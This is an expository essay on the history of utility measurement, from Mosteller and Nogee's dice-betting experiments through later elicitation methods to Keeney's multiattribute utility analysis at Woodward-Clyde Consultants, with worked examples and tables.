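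They gave refusing the bet a utility of 0 and losing five cents a utility of −1. Suppose a subject has a chance *p* of beating the hand and is indifferent between refusing and playing for a prize of M. Then

p·u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

Each hand therefore fixes a utility in advance, and the experimenters only have to find the amount of money with that utility. They used seven hands, which gave seven points on each subject's utility curve. The last column below shows the prize at which each bet would break even on average.

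| Chance of beating the hand | Utility of the prize at indifference | Fair prize |
|---|---|---|
| 66.67% | 0.5 | 2.5¢ |
| 49.75% | 1 | 5¢ |
| 33.22% | 2 | 10¢ |
| 16.67% | 5 | 25¢ |
| 8.95% | 10 | 51¢ |
| 4.71% | 20 | $1.01 |
| 0.98% | 101 | $5.07 |

A subject who would play the 16.67% hand only for a prize of at least 35 cents had a utility of 5 for that amount, although it was seven times the 5 cents he stood to lose. He was averse to risk, while a subject who would play for 20 cents was risk-seeking. Mosteller and Nogee varied the prize rather than the odds because they thought most people understood amounts of money better than probabilities.

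### Accepting a bet half the time

An experimenter can't observe indifference directly, because a subject either plays or refuses. Mosteller and Nogee borrowed a solution from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. He had asked people to compare the same pairs of stimuli, such as two lights, many times. Their judgments fluctuated, so he counted one light as brighter if they picked it more than half the time. Mosteller and Nogee offered each hand repeatedly with different prizes, plotted how often the subject played at each prize, and drew a curve through the points. They took the prize at which the curve crossed 50% as his indifference point. For example, if he played 40% of the time for 9 cents and 60% of the time for 11 cents, his indifference point would be about 10 cents.

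Knowles objects in *Estimating Utility Functions* that this procedure contradicts the theory it is meant to test. Someone who satisfies the axioms and prefers playing for 11 cents to refusing will play every time. Mosteller and Nogee knew this, and wrote that their subjects were less consistent than von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed and that psychologists usually find preference to be a matter of degree. They used the term "zone of inconsistency" for the range of prizes for which a subject sometimes played and sometimes refused.

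How often a subject accepts a bet shows how close he is to changing his mind, which a single choice does not. But the frequency measures one preference only if that preference stays the same while the experimenter counts. A man who played half the time might have been indifferent throughout, or eager when he was winning and reluctant when he was losing. Mosteller and Nogee's subjects played for weeks, and the amount of money in front of them seemed to affect their choices. They also learned at different rates, because the dice were rolled only when a subject accepted a bet, so cautious subjects saw fewer bets played out.

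### Students, guardsmen and harder gambles

Mosteller and Nogee obtained a utility curve for every subject except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to be averse to risk and the guardsmen tended to seek it. The Harvard Crimson's *'Roll' em!' Cry Soc. Rel. Guinea Pigs* reported in 1950 that the students insisted on fair odds, while the guardsmen would bet against the odds if the prize was interesting enough. Mosteller told the paper that a dollar meant more to the guardsmen. That explanation treats the curves as a measure of how much people value money, but Ellsberg pointed out a few years later that choices between gambles cannot establish this by themselves.

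The experimenters then used the curves to predict choices about harder bets, with two hands on the card and a prize for each. Suppose a subject has a 10% chance of beating both hands and winning a prize with a utility of 6, a 20% chance of beating only the weaker hand and winning a prize with a utility of 1, and a 70% chance of beating neither and losing five cents, which has a utility of −1. The bet's expected utility is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.1, above the 0 he gets by refusing, so the prediction is that he will play more than half the time. Mosteller and Nogee found that such predictions were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". The zones of inconsistency were also wider for these bets than for the simple ones.

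Friedman and Savage thought the results justified "mild optimism" about expected utility. Critics, including Allais and Ellsberg, found the results inconclusive or doubted that they applied beyond nickel bets. The critics had the better case, since a theory can get the general direction right without being true. But the experiment showed how expected utility could fail, and Moscati notes that Allais's own theory offered no comparable test.

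### One answer, two unknowns

Mosteller and Nogee also assumed that people who know the odds act on them. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, soon found that gamblers behave as if the chances were different from the stated ones, which invalidates the calculation. For example, the subject who wants 35 cents before he will play a hand he has one chance in six of beating may have a utility of 5 for 35 cents. Or he may value money at face value, so that 35 cents has a utility of 7, but treat one chance in six as if it were one in eight. The bet is then worth 7/8 − 7/8 = 0 to him, so he is indifferent at the same prize. His answer gives one equation with two unknowns, his utility for the money and the probability he acts on, so it can't show which explanation is right.

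At Stanford in the spring of 1954, the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel looked for a way around this. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) describes their search for an event that people treat as equally likely to happen or not. A coin failed because most subjects in the pilot studies preferred one side. Odd and even numbers on a die also failed, as did matching and non-matching pairs of coins. Finally, the researchers had dice made with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three, such as ZOJ and ZEJ, choosing syllables that call almost nothing to mind.

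To check that a subject treated the two syllables as equally likely, the experimenters offered him pairs of bets that differed by one cent. In one pair, he could win 17 cents on QUG and lose 10 on QUJ, or win 17 on QUJ and lose 11 on QUG. A subject who considered the syllables equally likely would take the first bet, to avoid losing the extra cent. Other pairs attached the extra cent to the other bet. All nineteen subjects, who were male students, passed.

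### Equal steps of utility

The students had signed up to staple papers for a dollar an hour. The experimenters offered them a chance to gamble with two hours' pay instead, and warned that anyone who lost it all would have to staple for nothing until the time was up. They had each student make most of his choices before any dice were thrown, so that winning and losing streaks wouldn't affect his answers.

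If two bets depend on the same even-chance event, the probability cancels. A subject is indifferent between "x on ZOJ, y on ZEJ" and "v on ZOJ, w on ZEJ" exactly when

u(x) + u(y) = u(v) + u(w).

The experimenters set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and of winning 6 cents at +1. They then looked for a larger loss such that a bet between winning 6 cents and suffering that loss was as good as losing 4 cents for certain. The certain loss occurs under both outcomes of the bet, so it counts twice, for a total of −2. The larger loss must therefore have a utility of −3, since 1 − 3 = −2. They used this loss to find the gain with a utility of +3, and continued in the same way to −5 and +5.

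Offers came in whole cents, so the method gave a range for each amount. Here are the ranges for two subjects, next to the amounts for someone whose utility is proportional to money.

| Utility | Subject 1 | Subject 9 | Proportional to money |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −18 to −15¢ | −35 to −29¢ | −24¢ |
| −3 | −11 to −10¢ | −12 to −11¢ | −14¢ |
| −1 | −4¢ | −4¢ | −4¢ |
| +1 | 6¢ | 6¢ | 6¢ |
| +3 | 11 to 12¢ | 16 to 18¢ | 16¢ |
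| +5 | 14 to 18¢ | 43 to 50¢ | 26¢ |

For Subject 1, 14 to 18 cents had the utility that the proportional scale assigns to 26 cents. According to Moscati, ten of the fifteen subjects with measurable curves, including Subject 1, sought risk over gains and avoided it over losses. Two showed the opposite pattern, and three had roughly straight lines.

Davidson and colleagues also criticised the Harvard experiment for having no systematic check on its scale. Finding numbers that fit the answers used to calculate them is not enough to establish that utility has been measured on a cardinal scale, so in their own experiment they calculated some of the same amounts again in other ways. Fifteen of the nineteen subjects passed every check, as closely as whole-cent amounts allowed. Of the four who failed, two disliked gambling with their pay and two were tense and knew they were choosing erratically.

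The procedure left some room for adjustment. For a third of the subjects, the first check suggested that the loss with utility −3 was slightly wrong. The experimenters attributed the error to a taste or distaste for gambling, since that loss came from the only comparison with a sure thing. They changed the loss by a cent and recalculated. Three further checks followed, so this adjustment could not guarantee a pass.

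The results were also fairly stable. The experimenters retested eight subjects after a few days or weeks, two of them twice. In 42 of the 48 comparisons between sessions, the new range overlapped the old one. Within a session, subjects almost never changed their minds about a pair of bets. Davidson and colleagues attribute this consistency mainly to the simplicity of the choices, but concede that Mosteller and Nogee's definition of indifference by frequency would work better in less controlled conditions.

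Once they had measured a subject's utilities, they could measure his subjective probabilities. They did this for seven subjects with a four-sided die, and five gave consistent answers. On average, these five treated a probability of 0.25 as about 0.21. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that Mosteller and Nogee's assumption was unsafe.

### From confidence to scepticism

In their 1957 textbook, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called the Stanford experiment "the most elegant in the area" but doubted that its measurements would hold outside the laboratory. Suppes himself said in 1961 that such studies were still too fragile to support the claims people made for utility theory, and he wanted measurements of important decisions. Even a small change of prize had caused trouble in 1955, when he and Davidson offered seven music students gambles for classical records. Many of the students'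 choices were intransitive, probably because the records seemed too similar.

In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak asked two Yale students for the lowest prices at which they would sell various gambles. The experiment measured the same point on the utility curve in two ways, so the two prices should have been equal. Knowles reports that most pairs were not, although the gaps shrank between sessions as the students got used to the task. One could still read the shrinking gaps as evidence that people come closer to maximizing expected utility with practice.

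That reading became harder to defend over the next two decades. Moscati (2017), in *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985*, describes how confidence in the 1950s gave way to scepticism from the mid-1970s, about both the theory and the measurements based on it. Experiments had begun to show that the errors were systematic. Practice and averaging can reduce random errors, but two methods that err in different directions will keep giving different results however many answers the experimenter collects.

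### Asking for a sure amount or for a probability

An analyst can fix the gamble and ask for the sure amount that is exactly as good, instead of asking for an indifference probability. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested whether the two methods agree by asking the same people both kinds of question. Suppose someone says that an even chance of $1,000 or nothing is worth a sure $400. Later the analyst asks what chance of $1,000 would be exactly as good as a sure $400. The answer should be 50%, even if the person distorts probabilities, because the distortion is the same both times. If she says 60%, her utility for $400 is 0.5 by one method and 0.6 by the other.

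Hershey and Schoemaker found that asking for probabilities gave systematically higher utilities. Higher utilities for sure amounts between the best and worst outcomes make a person look more risk-averse.

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) shows how large the gap can be. Students and medical residents were asked to imagine choosing between operations that would leave them different numbers of years to live. The table gives average results on a scale where 6 years is 0 and the longest life in the questions, which averaged 31.5 years, is 1. The first column of utilities comes from a third method, explained in the next part. The values in the column for sure amounts are interpolated between the average answers.

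| Years of life | Trade-off method | Asking for a sure amount | Asking for a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 17.0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 23.1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The differences are large enough to reverse medical advice. Suppose a patient can have 11.3 years for certain or an even chance of 6 or 31.5 years. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5. An analyst who asked for probabilities would recommend the certain 11.3 years, and one who used either of the other methods would recommend the gamble. In a second experiment, about money, the differences were smaller. Asking for a probability still gave the highest utilities, but the other two methods did not differ significantly.

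### Trading off one gamble against another

In the trade-off method, people compare two gambles rather than a gamble and a sure thing. In the money experiment, Wakker and Deneffe described two foreign investments whose returns depended on which of two candidates won an election. The first would pay 80,000 marks if candidate 1 won and 100,000 if candidate 2 won. The second would pay only 10,000 if candidate 1 won. Wakker and Deneffe asked how much the second would have to pay if candidate 2 won for the two investments to be equally good.

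Thirteen finance researchers answered about 215,000 marks on average. Let *q* be the chance that someone attaches to candidate 2. Indifference means that the extra money under candidate 2 exactly makes up for the loss under candidate 1:

q·[u(215,000) − u(100,000)] = (1 − q)·[u(80,000) − u(10,000)].

Wakker and Deneffe then replaced the 100,000 in the first investment with each person's own answer and asked again. The average was now about 345,000. Nothing on the right-hand side has changed, so

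q·[u(345,000) − u(215,000)] = q·[u(215,000) − u(100,000)],

and *q* cancels. Each step is worth the same amount of utility, whatever the person thinks of candidate 2's chances. Two more questions took the average to 503,000 and then 709,000 marks. The steps grow from about 115,000 marks to about 206,000, which shows that each extra mark adds less utility than the one before.

The trade-off method needs only an event that people treat the same way from one question to the next, whereas Davidson and his colleagues needed one that people treated as exactly even. The method therefore gives the right utilities even for someone who distorts probabilities in the way that several alternatives to expected utility theory describe. An adviser can combine these utilities with the best available estimate of the odds. Predicting what the same person would choose without advice also requires measuring the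 distortion.

The method requires more questions, and more complicated ones. Because each answer becomes part of the next question, a careless first reply affects the whole curve. Wakker and Deneffe dropped nine of their 54 subjects in the life experiment for incomplete or confused answers, and another four because no number of years would have made them indifferent in the last question.

Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville had earlier proposed another method that compares gambles only with other gambles. Their paper *Lottery Equivalents* lists three faults in the conventional questions: the resulting curve depends on which probabilities the analyst uses, errors pass from one answer to the next, and the range of outcomes keeps changing. Certainty itself seems to cause part of the trouble. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found that expected utility works well when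 neither option is close to certain but fails near certainty for about 40% of subjects. They also rejected distorted probabilities as the explanation. If they are right, avoiding sure things is still good practice, but Wakker and Deneffe's explanation of why it helps would need revising.

### Revealing preferences or creating them

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared the gambles people chose with the prices they put on them, and found a conflict that better questions about gambles may not remove. When offered a pair of gambles such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $50, many people choose the safer one but name a higher price for the one with the larger prize. Someone who does so might price the safer gamble at $8 and the riskier one at $12. She then finds the riskier gamble as good as $12,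 prefers $12 to $8, finds $8 as good as the safer gamble, and prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one. If her answers are all sincere, her preferences are circular, and no utility function can represent them.

One response is that she has a definite preference and one of the questions distorts it. For example, asking for a price might draw her attention to the size of the prize. An analyst should then find out which question does this and stop using it. Some theorists have instead given up transitivity, which allows her circular choices to reflect her real preferences. Slovic and Lichtenstein came to the more radical view that people often have no settled preference and construct one when asked. The form of the question then helps determine the answer, and the true utility an analyst looks for behind it may not exist.

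The stable results at Stanford cannot show whether people have settled preferences or construct them when asked, because someone who constructs an answer in the same way each time will also give the same answer each time. Agreement between different methods would be better evidence of settled preferences, but the methods often disagree. The Yale students' improvement with practice is also ambiguous, since they might have been discovering what they wanted or learning a rule for setting prices. The constructed view is most plausible for unfamiliar choices, such as trading years of life against risk, and much less plausible for simple ones, such as whether to take ten dollars or five.

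An adviser may reasonably help a client construct a preference. Wakker and Deneffe say they designed their method to construct a utility function that represents the client, and that the client should resolve inconsistencies rather than accept them. A client who sees that her prices and choices conflict can think about which she would stand by. Someone who infers her utilities from old records cannot ask her to do that, and will get a different function depending on whether the records contain prices or choices.

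### Modelling errors in answers

Mosteller and Nogee used frequencies only to find the point where a subject played half the time. Later researchers have used the rest of the information by modelling the errors directly. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people make the same choice between risky options about 75% to 85% of the time. They assume that a person has a true utility function, but that a random error disturbs the expected utility of each option whenever the person chooses. With the kind of error they assume, the probability of choosing A over B is

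1 / (1 + exp(−[EU(A) − EU(B)]/σ)),

where EU is expected utility and σ is the typical size of the errors. When the two expected utilities are equal, the probability is one half, as in Mosteller and Nogee's definition. The further apart they are, the more consistently the person picks the better option. Developers use the same kind of formula to train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers.

The woman choosing between gambles A and B, with expected utilities of 0.575 and 0.55, would pick A about 62% of the time if σ were 0.05. An analyst who sees only that percentage cannot tell whether the gap in utility is small or her errors are large, but her other choices can separate the two. On her scale, a 60% chance of $1,000 is better than a 50% chance by exactly 0.10, whatever the shape of her curve. If she picks the 60% chance 88% of the time, σ must be about 0.05, and her choices between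 A and B then imply a gap of about 0.025.

Chen and Liu estimate the whole curve and σ together by finding the combination that makes the observed choices most probable. They assume no particular formula for the curve, only that it rises with money, is never too steep, and gives each extra dollar no more utility than the last. When the gambles have finitely many outcomes, standard software can reliably solve the resulting problem. Chen and Liu also prove limits on how far the estimate is likely to be from the true curve, and these limits can guide the choice of questions. They tested the method on a simulated decision-maker.

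The older experiments suggest two cautions about using the method on real people. Its third condition rules out risk-seeking, so it could not recover the curves of most of Mosteller and Nogee's guardsmen, or of the ten Stanford students who sought risk over gains. Using a single σ also treats every comparison as equally difficult. Few attentive people would choose a 50% chance of $1,000 over a 60% chance as often as 12% of the time. Mosteller and Nogee's subjects, however, became less consistent when the bets got harder. David Buschena and David Zilberman have used a model in which the size of the errors varies between decisions, which deals with the second problem but leaves more to estimate.

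Neither change would remove a bias caused by the question itself. If asking for a probability pushes most answers upwards, an analyst who treats the discrepancies as random error will get a more precise estimate of the wrong curve.

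## A company turns its aims into a utility function, 1972 to 1975

The laboratory experiments measured utility for one attribute at a time, usually money. A company's plans affect many attributes at once, so someone has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) describes how he helped executives at Woodward-Clyde Consultants make these trade-offs. The firm owned several engineering consultancies, whose work included designing earth dams and choosing sites for nuclear power plants. It took in about $25 million in fees in 1973, and only its senior professional staff could own shares.

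In 1972 the chairman, Richard Woodward, appointed a committee to write a long-range plan with quantified objectives. The committee started from the statement of purpose, in which the firm promised an environment where employees could "realize their personal, professional, and financial goals".

### Twelve attributes and their weights

The committee turned that sentence into an objectives hierarchy, a tree in which each aim branches into more specific ones until every branch ends in something measurable. It divided the overall aim into financial growth and growth in professional capabilities, weighted them equally, and then divided each again. An attribute's weight is the product of the shares along the path to it. Professional capabilities had 0.5 of the total, scope had 0.5 of that, geographic scope 0.4 of that, and coverage of the United States 0.75 of that, so US coverage had a weight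 of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.075.

| 1972 attribute | Weight | Range | Change by 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to attract shareholders' investment | 0.08 | 0–5 (shares requested, relative to fees) | Dropped |
| Retained earnings | 0.12 | 0–8% of fees | Kept |
| Contribution to retirement plan | 0.045 | 0–10% of fees | Merged into growth of the plan |
| Return on retirement plan's investments | 0.105 | 0–20% | Merged into growth of the plan |
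| Base compensation | 0.09 | 0–20% annual increase | Kept |
| Incentive compensation | 0.06 | 0–8% of fees | Kept |
| US coverage | 0.075 | 25–100% of centres with relevant work | Kept |
| Coverage outside the US | 0.025 | 0–50% of centres with relevant work | Now foreign fees as a percentage of US fees |
| Scope of services | 0.15 | 25–100% of the disciplines needed | Kept |
| Relevant experience | 0.125 | 25–100% of the man-years required | Now the percentage of fees spent on adding to it |
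| Formal training | 0.075 | 1–3 degrees per professional | Range narrowed to 1.5–2.5 |
| Professional development | 0.05 | 0–2% of fees | Now excludes spending on relevant experience |

For each attribute, the committee drew a value function from 0 to 1 and marked the firm's present position and the best one it thought achievable. It multiplied the difference in value between the two by the attribute's weight and called the result a deficiency. For example, if US coverage had a value of 0.4 and could reach 0.8, its deficiency would be 0.075 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.03. The committee ranked the deficiencies and recommended policies to reduce them.

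Keeney worked on the next version with Keshavan Nair, a committee member and a vice-president of one of the firm's companies. Keeney lists four faults in the 1972 version. The committee had set the weights without considering the ranges of the attributes. It had estimated each value function directly and separately from the others. The overall function was a value function, so its average could not guide a choice between policies with uncertain results. The function also added up scores, so the committee could not use it to examine overlap between objectives. The committee and the board still thought the 1972 version was a big improvement on objectives that nobody had written down.

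### A weight means nothing without a range

Retained earnings, the profits a firm keeps instead of paying out, had a weight of 0.12, and base compensation, measured by annual raises, had 0.09. Each weight applies to a whole range. Moving retained earnings from 0 to 8% of fees adds 0.12 to the total, and moving annual raises from 0 to 20% adds 0.09. The weights therefore don't imply that retained earnings matter a third more than pay. If value rises in a straight line along each range, one percentage point of retained earnings adds 0.12 ÷ 8 = 0.015, and one point of raises adds 0.09 ÷ 20 = 0.0045.

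Suppose a policy would reduce the firm's retained earnings by 2 points and add 8 points to raises. The first change lowers utility by 0.030 and the second increases it by 0.036, so the firm should adopt the policy. If someone changes the scale for raises to run from 0 to 30% but leaves the weight at 0.09, a point of raises is worth only 0.003. The gain from raises falls to 0.024, and the firm should reject the policy even though its preferences haven't changed. To preserve the original trade-off, the weight on raises would have to increase by half relative to the others.

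So an analyst has to ask about specific changes rather than whether pay is more important than profit. For example, the question could be whether going from no raises to 20% raises would be better than going from no retained earnings to 8%. People seem inclined to answer the vaguer question anyway. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* reports an experiment in which subjects weighed the cost of pollution control against emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Nearly all of them gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory prescribes, and this error led to poor choices in a simulated policy decision. In the best-fitting model, people set the weights from their general attitudes about which objectives matter more. Someone who thinks health is more important than money will then put a high weight on emissions even if the reduction on offer would prevent very little illness.

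### Better measures, and fewer of them

Keeney and Nair looked for a better attribute for each objective. Formal training needed the most thought. The committee counted a bachelor's degree as one, a master's as two and a doctorate as three, and in 1972 it had set the ideal average at 2.25 per professional. Nair and Keeney tabulated the mixes of staff that would produce each average. If a quarter of the professionals had only a bachelor's degree, half would need doctorates for the average to reach 2.25, which was more than the firm wanted. Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1. He also decided that the firm could not keep anything like its present form near either end of the original scale, so they narrowed the range to 1.5 to 2.5.

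The 1974 committee asked why the firm wanted work abroad, then changed the measure of it from the number of foreign centres to foreign fees as a percentage of US fees. The firm's main reasons were to soften the effect of an American recession and to take advantage of current opportunities overseas. The fee percentage measures the firm's exposure to a recession more directly than the number of centres does, and it is easier to look up.

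The new measure of relevant experience is harder to defend. The old one compared the experience the staff had with the experience the work required. The new one is the percentage of fees spent on a programme to increase staff experience, mostly by paying for employees to work under experienced colleagues. Keeney explained that the firm now cared about the increase rather than the level. But spending is only a proxy for the increase, so a badly run programme scores as well as a good one with the same budget.

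The committee cut the list from twelve attributes to ten. It had included the ability to attract shareholders' investment to show whether senior staff wanted to invest in the firm and could afford to. It dropped this attribute as redundant after deciding that retained earnings already covered their willingness to invest and pay covered their ability to do so. It also merged the two retirement attributes into one, the annual growth of the retirement plan's assets, because both served the same objective.

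### Two kinds of independence

Ten attributes with five levels each can be combined in 9,765,625 ways, too many for anyone to compare each outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst. Analysts avoid this problem by checking whether preferences have a simple structure.

A pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the trade-off between the two does not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose Nair would accept a fall in retained earnings from 5% to 4% in return for a given improvement in US coverage. If the pair is preferentially independent, he would accept the same exchange whether salaries were rising quickly or not at all.

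Keeney and Nair found a case where this failed. They had considered splitting base compensation into three attributes, one for senior principals, one for junior principals and associates, and one for candidates for associate. But the amount of retained earnings that seemed reasonable to give up for the candidates' raises depended on what the other two groups were getting. If the senior people had received large raises, it was fair to give up more to bring the candidates up to a comparable level. Keeney and Nair kept a single attribute for base compensation and relied on committee members to consider fairness when answering questions about it. This solved the mathematical problem, but the resulting function gives a 10% average raise the same score whether it is shared equally or goes mostly to the principals.

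An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles on that attribute alone do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Nair found retained earnings of 2% for certain as good as an even chance of 0 or 8%. If retained earnings are utility independent, his answer would still be 2% even when the retirement plan was shrinking or the firm was losing its best engineers. The condition would fail for an executive who became more cautious about earnings when everything else was going badly. Keeney and Nair checked the condition for retained earnings, and for several other attributes as a test of consistency, and found that it held.

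### Keeney's theorem

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives the theorem that makes these checks worthwhile. Take three or more attributes. Suppose that one of them, say retained earnings, is utility independent of all the others, and that every pair made up of retained earnings and one other attribute is preferentially independent of the rest. Then the utility function has one of two forms. The additive form is

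u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ,

and the multiplicative form is

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

Here u₁ to uₙ are utility functions for the separate attributes, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The numbers k₁ to kₙ lie between 0 and 1 and are the scaling constants. Each one is the overall utility of having that attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst. If the scaling constants add up to 1, the function is additive. If they do not, it is multiplicative, and the extra constant k follows from the requirement that the best outcome has a utility of 1:

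1 + k = (1 + kk₁)(1 + kk₂) … (1 + kkₙ).

For ten attributes, the analyst needs only ten curves and ten constants. The analyst never has to ask about a trade-off among more than two attributes or a gamble in which more than one attribute varies.

With only two attributes, X and Y, the theorem requires each to be utility independent of the other, and the proof is short. If X is utility independent, a change in Y can alter only the zero and the unit of the utility scale for X. So for some function b,

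u(x, y) = k₂u₂(y) + b(y)·k₁u₁(x).

The same reasoning for Y gives, for some function c,

u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + c(x)·k₂u₂(y).

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

[b(y) − 1] / [k₂u₂(y)] = [c(x) − 1] / [k₁u₁(x)].

The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal some constant k. Putting that back into either equation gives

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂.

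If k is zero, this is the additive form. Otherwise, multiplying by k and adding 1 turns it into the multiplicative one.

Neither of Keeney's forms can represent every preference, because in both of them the best level of one attribute is the same whatever the levels of the others. They cannot represent, for example, Abbas's value function for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, in which the preferred thickness of the peanut butter depends on the thickness of the jelly. For Woodward-Clyde, both forms imply that 2.1 degrees per professional is ideal regardless of which services the firm offers. That may be true over a few years, but a firm that moved into more specialised research would probably want more doctorates.

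### What the sign of k means

Suppose there are only two attributes, retained earnings and formal training, and each has a scaling constant of 0.6. The utility of having both at their best must be 1, so

0.6 + 0.6 + k × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1,

which gives k = −0.2 ÷ 0.36, or about −0.56. Getting the first attribute to its best level adds 0.6, and getting the second there as well adds only 0.4. The attributes are partial substitutes, since having one makes the other less urgent.

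Two coin tosses show what this implies about risk. In the all-or-nothing toss, the firm gets either the best retained earnings and the best training or the worst of both. In the one-of-each toss, it gets the best of one and the worst of the other, and the coin decides which.

| Each scaling constant | k | All-or-nothing toss | One-of-each toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.56 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | additive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
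| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Each attribute has the same chance of being at its best under both tosses, so someone with an additive function is indifferent between them. Someone with a negative k prefers the toss that guarantees one good result. Someone with a positive k prefers the all-or-nothing toss, because the attributes are complements, each worth more with the other, like a camera and its lens. An analyst can therefore test whether the additive form fits by asking someone to choose between the two tosses.

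### Nair's scaling constants

To rank the ten scaling constants, Nair imagined the firm at the worst level on every attribute and chose the one he would most like to move to its best level. He picked retained earnings first, then formal training, and so on. He then compared attributes in nine pairs to find the relative sizes of the constants. For instance, he judged that retained earnings of 3% with no growth in the retirement plan was as good as 30% growth in the plan with no retained earnings. On his curve for retained earnings, 3% had a utility of 0.66, so the constant for the retirement plan had to be 0.66 times the one for retained earnings.

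To set the absolute sizes of the scaling constants, Nair had to answer a much harder question. He compared retained earnings of 8%, with the other nine attributes at their worst, to a gamble that would put all ten attributes at either their best or their worst. He then had to say what probability of the best outcome would make the two options equally good. By trial and error he settled on 0.67, which became the scaling constant for retained earnings. This made the constant for the retirement plan about 0.44, and the ten constants added up to 4.505.

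A total so far above 1 puts k between −1 and −0.997. Utility then works almost like the chance that at least one of ten independent alarms will go off, where each alarm's chance is an attribute's scaling constant times its utility. Retained earnings and the retirement plan at their best give about 0.67 + 0.44 − 0.67 × 0.44 = 0.82, even if salaries are frozen and every other attribute is at its worst. The other eight attributes together can add only 0.18. A firm with a utility of 0.5 on every attribute scores at least 0.92, so Nair should prefer that position to a 90% chance of the best on everything and a 10% chance of the worst.

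Keeney calls this "complementarity", but by the usual definition the attributes are close substitutes. He attributes it to the committee's view that a firm with high retained earnings can look after its other objectives later. Nair's answer to the hard question therefore depended on the period the attributes covered. It was 0.75 for a single year, because the firm could make up for a bad year in the next one, and 0.67 for three-year averages, which Keeney used in the final version.

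This explanation suggests that the constant for retained earnings mixes a preference with a forecast. Nair valued the earnings partly for what the firm could buy with them. If an analyst put his function into a planning model that already predicted how the firm would spend its earnings, the model would count those benefits twice.

The extreme value of k also depends heavily on one answer, Nair's 0.67. If he had answered about 0.15 and the relative sizes of the constants had stayed the same, they would have added up to 1 and the function would have been additive. Keeney worked out what several different answers would imply for other choices, including the chance of perfection that would be as good as a middling result on everything. Nair looked at these figures and stayed with 0.67. That is some evidence that he meant it, but someone who finds the original question difficult may not find its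 implications much easier to judge.

### What the firm did with the function

Nair repeated the interviews with each of the other members of the 1974 planning committee, and they made small changes to produce what Keeney describes as a consensus function for the company. The executives used it to discuss disagreements and check their intuitions, and nobody expected the board to follow it. One of them said he had made such trade-offs all his life but that the process had "always been somewhat fuzzy". Several attributes were shares of the same fees, so the firm could also use the function to look for the best way to divide income among salaries, retained earnings, bonuses, training and pensions.

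In late 1974 Woodward-Clyde changed from a holding company to a single firm with five regional divisions. Many directors judged the proposed change by asking whether it would improve performance on the listed attributes, without calculating expected utilities, so the list seems to have helped them more than the numbers did. Keeney was a consultant to the firm, and the favourable opinions he reports come from people who had put a lot of time into the project. The firm also paid for a group to bring decision analysis into its consulting work, which is better evidence that it found the method useful.

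The consensus function represents executives, although the statement of purpose is about the goals of employees in general. J. G. Gros's study of where to build nuclear power plants in New England instead kept separate utility functions for environmentalists, power companies, regulators and local groups. Separate functions show who would gain and lose from each site, but they don't determine which site to choose.

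A more direct way to test a utility function is to compare it with choices that were not used to build it. Keeney describes a 1965 study in which Yntema and Klem did this with twenty US Air Force pilots. They built a function for each pilot over cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel, then asked him which landing situation he would prefer in each of forty pairs. They judged the agreement between the functions and the pilots' choices satisfactory. Their functions had a form related to Keeney's multiplicative one but more flexible, with eight scaling constants for three attributes, so the result does not show that his simpler form would have done as well.

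The best-known public application from these years was a study for Mexico's Ministry of Public Works, which had to advise the president in 1971 on airports for Mexico City for the rest of the century. *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) evaluated strategies by their cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and access times. Richard de Neufville, Howard Raiffa and Keeney worked with the ministry and used the Director of Airports' utility function to compare different ways of dividing domestic, international and military flights between sites. They then built a second model to assess how the government should proceed, adding political effects, flexibility and prestige. Keeney wrote in 1975 that the work had a major effect on the ministry's recommendations but an unclear effect on the final decision. The president, whose utilities nobody had measured, was free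 to weigh the attributes differently from an airport official.

### Can people list their own objectives?

All of this assumes that the list of objectives is reasonably complete. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people can produce such a list for decisions that matter to them. In the first two studies, business students listed their objectives for choosing an MBA programme, a choice they had already made. In the third, students looking for summer internships listed their objectives for choosing one. The internship students had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

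The students then saw a master list of about thirty possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and matched these to the ones they had written down. A ticked objective with no match was one they recognised as their own but had not thought of.

| | MBA choice, first study | MBA choice, second study | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
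| Matched to the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
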